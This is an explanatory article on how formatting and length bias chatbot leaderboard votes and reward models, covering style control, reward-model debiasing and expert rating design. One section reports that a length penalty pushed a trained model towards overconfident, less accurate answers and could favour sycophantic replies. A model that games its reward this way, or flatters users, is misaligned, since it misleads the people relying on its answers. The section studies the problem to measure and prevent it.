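| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Odds that are 19% higher raise a 50% chance of winning to about 54%. The estimates shrink from the first column to the second because the features usually occur together. For example, an answer with headers tends to have bold text too. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, the estimate for bold text fell again, to 11%. The estimate for length was 8%.

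Varied vocabulary predicted votes more strongly than bold text did. Answers with one standard deviation more variety, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, had 17% higher odds of winning. Voters may like rich language, or they may like specific answers, which also use more different words.

These effects are small in any one vote, but they add up when a model formats nearly all its answers heavily. Correcting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th. Correcting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. With this full correction, the open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard has its own style control, and on 27 July 2026 switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

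Anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium will find the corrected ranking more believable. To get better evidence than that, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If the correction removes bias, the corrected ranking should agree with them more closely. These are the correlations, where 1 would mean an identical order:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Corrected for formatting | Fully corrected |
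|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Correcting for formatting lowered agreement with all seven benchmarks. None of the declines was statistically significant, since every 95% interval included zero, although FrontierMath's ended exactly at zero. Seven declines out of seven would be unlikely by chance if the benchmarks were independent, but they test overlapping skills on many of the same models, so we can conclude only that the correction didn't detectably help.

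Style correction may still have helped in ways these benchmarks can't detect. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved so far on the live site, aren't in the comparison with the Epoch index. Most of the benchmarks also test difficult science, mathematics or programming, while a typical voter asks for an explanation or help with a letter. A ranking could become a better guide to accuracy on everyday requests without agreeing more closely with FrontierMath.

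### Bias or a sign of quality

There is a simple reason why a correction might not help. Suppose that bold text itself sways voters, adding *b* points for each standard deviation. Suppose also that answers with more bold text tend to be better, by *c* points, perhaps because a model that has understood the question can also organize its answer. The votes then show only the total:

γ = b + c

A fair correction would subtract only *b*, but style control subtracts both *b* and *c*. In the French votes, γ for bold text was ln(1.19), or about 0.17, so a model that uses one standard deviation more bold text than its rivals loses about 30 points on the chess rating scale. That loss is fair if *c* is zero, but if *b* is zero, the correction penalizes the model for giving better answers. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of γ more precise, but it wouldn't reveal how much of γ is *b* and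 how much is *c*.

Zilinskas and colleagues found some patterns that bear on the division, but none that settles it. Models that use more formatting have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but those ratings come from the same votes. In the formula with only formatting terms, bold text went with 30% higher odds when people voted after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's work, or those who choose to continue may have different requests or read more carefully to begin with.

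An experiment like the rewriting tests with hired raters could separate *b* from *c*. A voting site would randomly assign voters to see the same answer with or without its bold text. A program can strip formatting instantly, but length is harder to change without changing the content. Li and colleagues said when they introduced style control that they hoped to run randomized trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. In the meantime, they recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side so readers can see which positions depend on the correction.

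### When people want the style

Voters may find a well-formatted answer more useful, so even a perfect estimate of *b* would not show that they had made a mistake. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) treat style as one of the things people want from an answer. They took about 128,000 English votes from Arena and had a language model score every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, so their formula has a term for accuracy as well as terms for style.

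Accuracy mattered most, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. All else equal, a typical user would choose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect answer over one scored 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60% of the time, so extra length could outweigh the last three points of accuracy. The formula already accounts for accuracy, so long answers don't seem to win just by being more accurate, though they may be more complete. The accuracy scores also contain errors. A second language model put answers in the same band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time and often disagreed about the middle band.

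The formula also allows tastes to differ between users. A typical user would choose an answer with a table over the same answer without one 54% of the time, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer no table. They also estimate that 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers. Style control uses a single γ for everyone, so it subtracts an average taste that many voters don't share.

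A company that wants to please its users would do better to learn their tastes than to remove those tastes from the data. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that gets answers from ten models and shows the user one. Choosing the best answer for a typical user beat always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the sample, 54% of the time. Choosing for the user's own tastes raised this to 65%, even though the chosen models had lower average benchmark scores (63 against 70). Describing the user's tastes in the prompt to Gemini worked about as well, at 68%.

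The win rates come from the fitted formula, not from people voting on these choices, so they include whatever errors the original voters made. For example, 42% of the gain from describing tastes to Gemini came from adding links, and the formula raises an answer's win rate for a link whether or not the link works. The data also don't follow individual users over time, so some apparent differences between people may come from one person wanting different things on different days. The study gives good evidence that style matters to users, but it doesn't show that they would still want the longer answer if they knew it contained a mistake.

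### Taking length out of the reward model

Developers can also correct a reward model before they train with it. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount from its score for each token. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that this fits poorly, because the reward model's scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. Zhao, Cai and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the score from length alone. They then retrained the reward model to match people's choices while keeping its scores unrelated to that prediction.

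They tested the result on Anthropic's public preference data, in which people had preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the human choice:

| | All pairs | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
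| Zhao and colleagues' method | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The overall figure barely moved, although the reward model had changed considerably. It was a poor test anyway, because the human choices used as the standard contain the same preference for length. Zhao and colleagues got better evidence by having the reward models label pairs of answers and training chatbots on the labels. With the corrected labels, the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174, and the win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. They still doubt that length should count for nothing, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

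Most of these methods target length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style features, including the number of paragraphs, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) extends the idea to sycophancy.

### One bias in place of another

Removing the reward for one feature can push a model towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, repeating each setting four times. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Training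 without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused these changes in accuracy and confidence.

Part of the explanation is that expressing caution makes an answer longer. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but" lowers the score by 0.8 points, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Accuracy may also have fallen because a model that writes less has less room to work out an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the correction had worked.

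Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, but a penalty on length could favour sycophantic answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which can't reveal this kind of damage. The earlier bell-curve example shows why. If training no longer rewards length, every other feature that varies with length in the model's own answers shifts as well:

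change in a feature = −β × γ × (covariance of that feature with length)

Suppose β = 10, γ = 0.2 points per 100 words, and the standard deviations of length and quality are 100 words and 0.1 points. If a model's longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.05 and the correction lowers average quality by 0.1 points. If the correlation is −0.5 for another model, the same correction raises average quality by 0.1 points. The reward model and its test results are identical in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even when the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

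They also retested a published correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training favours some answers over others to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval after the correction. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before.

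Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none gave enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. In five of them, answer quality fell in at least one setting. None measured how confident the trained model's answers had become. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

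A style-controlled leaderboard could shift developers' efforts in the same way. If it corrects only for length, headers, lists and bold text, a developer can still win votes with a warmer tone, as Arena's figures on sentiment suggest.

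## What careful measurement requires and what it costs

An analyst who corrects votes after collecting them still can't tell a voter who checked an answer from one who skimmed it. The alternative is to collect better judgments from the start. Two of the best-documented public examples come from the chip maker Nvidia, which released two sets of comparisons along with the instructions its raters followed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first set, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second.

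### Deciding what counts as better

A rater without a written definition of quality has to invent one, and the easiest to apply relies on surface features. Nvidia gave its raters a ranked list instead. For the first set, the top criterion was doing what the user asked, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters were to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. For the second set, Wang and colleagues told raters that length should usually have no direct effect on their choice, though they could mark an answer down for irrelevant padding or for leaving out something important.

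The guidelines also explain how to weigh mistakes. Suppose a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong, while the other names England and gets both details right. Raters should choose the first answer, although it has two mistakes and the other has one, because the user asked about the winner.

Raters seem to follow such definitions, so a flaw in the definition ends up in the data. Wang and colleagues asked the raters of programming answers to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed common style rules, as well as whether it worked. They trained a reward model on these comparisons alone and tested it on RM-Bench, where it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. It was right 94.0% of the time when the correct answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time, barely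 better than guessing, when the wrong answer was. A reward model trained only on science and mathematics answers scored 90.6% and 70.1% in the same two cases. Asking raters to consider comments may have led the first model to score longer answers higher.

### One question or several

When raters answer a single overall question, one strong impression can decide their judgment. Nvidia's raters therefore scored each answer separately for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and helpfulness before they compared the two. Other researchers give raters a rubric that lists specifically what a good answer should contain and what mistakes it should avoid. The translators who used MQM similarly marked each error.

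In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that lawyers identified the better of two pieces of legal writing more often when they compared the pieces directly than when they scored each one with a rubric. The 51 practising lawyers assessed AI-written work on 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each piece to one of three quality levels, following instructions about depth, precision, completeness and similar qualities. Each lawyer compared pairs on some tasks and used a rubric written by legal experts on others. The lawyers put the better piece ahead 66.9% of the time when they compared pairs and 54.2% of the time with rubrics. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7.

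Much of this advantage may come from length, since the better pieces were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker piece in 300 pairs to reverse which piece was longer, and asked lawyers to judge these pairs too. They estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that share, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the result with rubrics. The lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to favor longer pieces, because a longer legal analysis may cover more possibilities. The rubrics may also have suited the test badly, since when lawyers scored a better and a worse piece on the same criterion, both got the same points about three quarters of the time.

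The right method also depends on what the judgments are for. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts' overall preferences are useful for ranking whole systems but not for assessing single answers or separate qualities. An automatic relevance score matched the experts' overall choice in at most 35.2% of cases. A developer therefore couldn't have told from those choices which answers were relevant, whereas a rubric at least records what was wrong with an answer.

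Rubrics help AI judges agree with people, but only somewhat. In *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers scholarly questions from 75 fields, human experts agreed with one another 84% of the time. The best AI judge fell 12.7 points short of that without a rubric and 9.6 points short with one. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting one overall standard into several parts didn't reliably make AI judges agree more with people.

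Asking people about each quality separately doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared AI-written surveys of research literature on their outline, content and references. Their verdicts on content matched their verdicts on outline 69.4% of the time, but matched their verdicts on references only 55.6%. Headings and section titles may have influenced the experts' verdicts on content, though a well-organized survey may also have better content.

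### Expertise, tools and time

Raters can judge substance only if they know the subject or can look it up. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on Nvidia's second dataset. They needed a relevant degree to judge science answers, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. General questions had no such requirement. All raters could search the web to check claims, but they couldn't use a chatbot. They skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset leaves out many of the questions on which a mistake would do the most harm.

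In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went further and required raters to search the web whenever a comparison needed fact-checking. Unlike Nvidia, they let raters consult chatbots, as long as the raters made the final decision.

Raters need to open the sources an answer cites. For Surge AI's expert-graded leaderboard, Antidote, specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience checked an answer about "repairing" dopamine receptors that cited a medical study after every claim. The links led to real papers that had nothing to do with the claims. A voter who saw only the neat citations would have had no reason to doubt them. Surge says its experts can spend hours on a single response, but doesn't report in its announcement how often they agree.

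Expertise is of limited use if experts don't take enough time over their judgments. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had a median of ten years' experience and could spend up to twenty minutes on each judgment, but they typically compared two pieces of legal work in under two minutes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have been this fast partly because they used shortcuts, such as favouring the longer piece.

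Raters also have to be better than the reward models and automatic metrics their labels are meant to improve. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), these already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human labels can improve them further.

### Screening crowd workers

Searching for unusually good crowd workers is cheaper than hiring experts. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried this with 200 US workers on Mechanical Turk. Each had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied the instructions and then judged three summaries on six qualities, such as whether everything in the summary came from the article. Sixty-two failed an attention check, and only 26 passed it and made at most one mistake. These 26 could go on to ten longer tasks, about an hour's work in all,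 and 12 finished. The search cost \$514, or about \$43 for each of the 12.

Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among unscreened workers. Judged by agreement alone, the screening looks very successful.

But when Zhang and colleagues compared the workers with experts on a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores was only 0.03. This estimate is too uncertain to show that the workers were wrong (the 95% interval is −0.61 to 0.65), but it does mean that their high agreement with one another isn't evidence that they were right. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts'.

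The screening may have failed to find accurate workers because the second stage tested stamina and consistency rather than accuracy. The first test also paid about \$2 an hour, which may have deterred capable people. OpenAI's summarization team used a better safeguard in 2020, regularly comparing raters' choices with the researchers' own.

### Repeated judgments and written reasons

Nvidia had three to five people judge each pair. Repeated judgments show how much a result depends on who judged. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for differences between raters makes results less statistically significant, and that buying more judgments per item is an efficient way to make up for this. OpenAI's summarization researchers preferred one label each on three times as many items, but they were mainly training a model.

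Repeated judgments also let researchers remove outliers. In Nvidia's first set, agreement between raters was initially 0.49 on a chance-corrected scale that counts large disagreements more heavily. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgments of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely, and left out pairs that came out as ties. Agreement rose to 0.88, though some of the increase was automatic, since removing disagreements always raises agreement.

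A filter like this screens out careless raters, but it can also remove the only careful one. Suppose four people judge a pair on a scale from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better). Three of them prefer B because it looks thorough, and they give +2, +2 and +3. The fourth discovers that B's main claim is false and gives −3. The filter discards the −3 and records +2. A developer could catch such cases by having an expert review a sample of the discarded judgments.

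*REALM* (2026) describes a method that keeps every judgment and estimates each rater's reliability while training the model. On one real dataset, where half the raters were barely better than chance, it reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for training on the correct labels. Majority voting was no better than using the raw labels when unreliable raters dominated. REALM succeeded with raters of mixed ability, but this doesn't show that it would work when nearly all of them share a bias.

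Written reasons help researchers find raters who have misunderstood the task. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons in their first set. About 61% discussed correctness, 24% discussed length, and 6% mentioned qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. This is encouraging, but raters who have read the guidelines know which reasons their employer wants to hear, and people can't always tell what swayed them. Reward models trained on the raters' choices provide a separate test of what influenced them.

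### What reward models learned from careful labels

Nvidia's first set contained only 7,118 usable pairs, compared with more than 160,000 in Anthropic's public preference data. Wang and colleagues report that a large reward model trained on Anthropic's data scored no more than 60% on a set of hard chat questions, where guessing would score 50%. The same model trained on Nvidia's ratings of the answers in its first set scored above 80%. Part of the difference is probably due to the answers themselves, since Anthropic's came from older, weaker models.

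For the second set, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and tested how often it picked the correct answer:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's second set, English | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Nvidia's second set, other languages | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Nvidia's first set | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork | 73.6% | 64.9% |

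The Skywork set had about 80,000 pairs, eleven times as many as Nvidia's first set, but led to worse results. INF-ORM and Skywork both combine earlier datasets, some of which were labelled by AI models. The comparison holds the base model fixed, and it's good evidence that a small, careful dataset can beat a larger one. It doesn't show that careful labelling alone made the difference, because the prompts, the answers and the money spent weren't held fixed.

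The labels didn't remove the preference for length, however. These figures show how often the reward models picked a short correct answer over a wrong one:

| The wrong answer was | Trained on English | Trained on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Also short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Longer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Longer and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |

Telling raters that length should rarely matter was therefore not enough to keep the English reward model from favouring longer answers. It's unclear why the other model did so much better, since its data came from different raters, prompts and answers.

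A small amount of careful human work can also guide cheaper automated judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had fewer than 20 trained people check comparisons. Language models then labelled many more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples, and reward models trained on the results filtered a much larger pool. They kept 26 million of 40 million pairs, and their best reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. Adding 12 million pairs without this checking had brought almost no improvement.

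### What the same budget buys

The price of a judgment varies widely. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowd workers labelled the opinions in short texts for about £0.41 per example, with three workers on each. Liu, Zeng and colleagues paid between \$0.10 and \$0.70 per pair. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' 242 hours at \$48,500, or about \$16 per judgment, although some of the lawyers donated their time. In *Preference Data*, Lambert puts the cost of a small contract with a data vendor at about \$500,000 over six weeks. Developers often discard much of the early work while they and the raters work out what they want.

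Suppose a developer wants to know how often model A's answers are better than model B's in substance. The developer can collect 10,000 one-minute votes, which take 167 hours, or 300 half-hour expert judgments, which take 150. If the models are close, the sampling error is 0.5/√*n*, or half a point for the votes and 2.9 points for the experts. Assume that A's attractive layout biases the votes by 5 points and the experts by 1 point. Combining bias and sampling error as before gives the typical total error:

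votes: √(5² + 0.5²) = 5.0 points

experts: √(1² + 2.9²) = 3.1 points

The experts win with a thirty-third as many judgments, but only because the assumed bias in the votes is large. Equal hours also don't mean equal cost. If experts earn five times as much per hour, the same money buys only 60 of their judgments:

| Bias in the votes | Error of 10,000 votes | Error of 300 expert judgments | Error of 60 expert judgments |
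|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| 3 points | 3.0 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| 5 points | 5.0 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| 10 points | 10.0 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

If experts and voters are paid the same, experts are the better choice once the bias in the votes exceeds about 3 points. If experts are paid five times as much, the bias has to exceed about 6.5 points. The case for experts is stronger with a larger budget, because 3,000 expert judgments would have an error of 1.4 points, while ten times as many votes would still be off by 5 points.

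The number of experts matters as well as the number of judgments. If only ten experts supply the 300 judgments, and their personal leanings typically differ from the average by 5 points, the total error rises from 3.1 to 3.4 points. With three experts, it would be 4.2 points.

Often the developer only needs to know which model is better. If model A's answers are better 70% of the time and the votes are biased against it by 5 points, A still wins 65% of them. Even 100 votes would almost certainly identify the better model. If A's answers are better only 52% of the time, the same bias reduces its share to 47%. With 10,000 votes, that is six standard errors below an even split, so the developer would be confident in the wrong model. Three hundred unbiased experts would favour the better model about three times in four, but their result would usually be too close to be conclusive. Settling the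 question would take about 2,400 expert judgments, or 1,200 hours.

A developer can also combine the two by collecting a cheap vote on every item and having experts check a random share *p*. The votes give a first estimate, and the differences between experts and votes on the checked items, divided by *p*, correct it. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out how to divide a fixed budget between the two. Minimizing the error for a given cost leads to

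p = √( (cost of a vote / cost of an expert judgment) × M / (V − M) )

*V* is the variance of the experts' verdicts, which is 0.25 when the verdicts are evenly split. *M* is the average squared difference between vote and verdict. If the vote and the verdict are each a choice between A and B, *M* is the share of items on which they disagree.

Suppose votes match the experts' verdicts on 85% of items and cost a thirtieth as much as those verdicts. Then *M* is 0.15, and experts should check about 22% of the items. The same 150 hours would cover about 1,170 items, about 260 of them with an expert check, and the sampling error would fall from 2.9 to 2.6 points. If the votes matched on 95% of items, the error would fall to 1.8 points. If they matched on fewer than about 75%, they would be too unreliable to help. Chatbot Arena's voters agreed with its founders' experts on 73% to 83% of battles,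 so adding such votes to an expert evaluation would save little.

### Limits of expert judgment

Experts often disagree about the right answer, although the budget example assumes that they agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts on each pair. Two experts judging the same pair made the same choice 71.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts, where people can reasonably want different things. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study matched the majority of their peers 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the work.

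Training can also make experts agree. The company that supplied most of Nvidia's raters for the second set produced mostly clear preferences, while the company that supplied the raters for other languages produced many more slight preferences and ties. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company's training encouraged strong verdicts, deliberately or not, though the prompts may also have differed in difficulty. If a developer dismisses every rater who disagrees with the research team, the remaining ratings may be consistent but reflect that team's taste.

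Surge's leaderboard relies on experts to judge answers to their own prompts, since they know what they needed. But an expert who made a mistake in the prompt may make it again when judging the answers, so Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers.

A small panel is also a poor guide to what the public wants. Ten cardiologists can say whether a chatbot's advice about chest pain is safe, but not whether most patients would find it reassuring or too long. To learn that, a developer needs many ordinary users, whose preferences for a friendly tone or a shorter answer are part of what the developer is trying to measure. Cheap comparisons also work well when the goal is visible in the text, as when OpenAI trained a model in 2019 to continue stories cheerfully.
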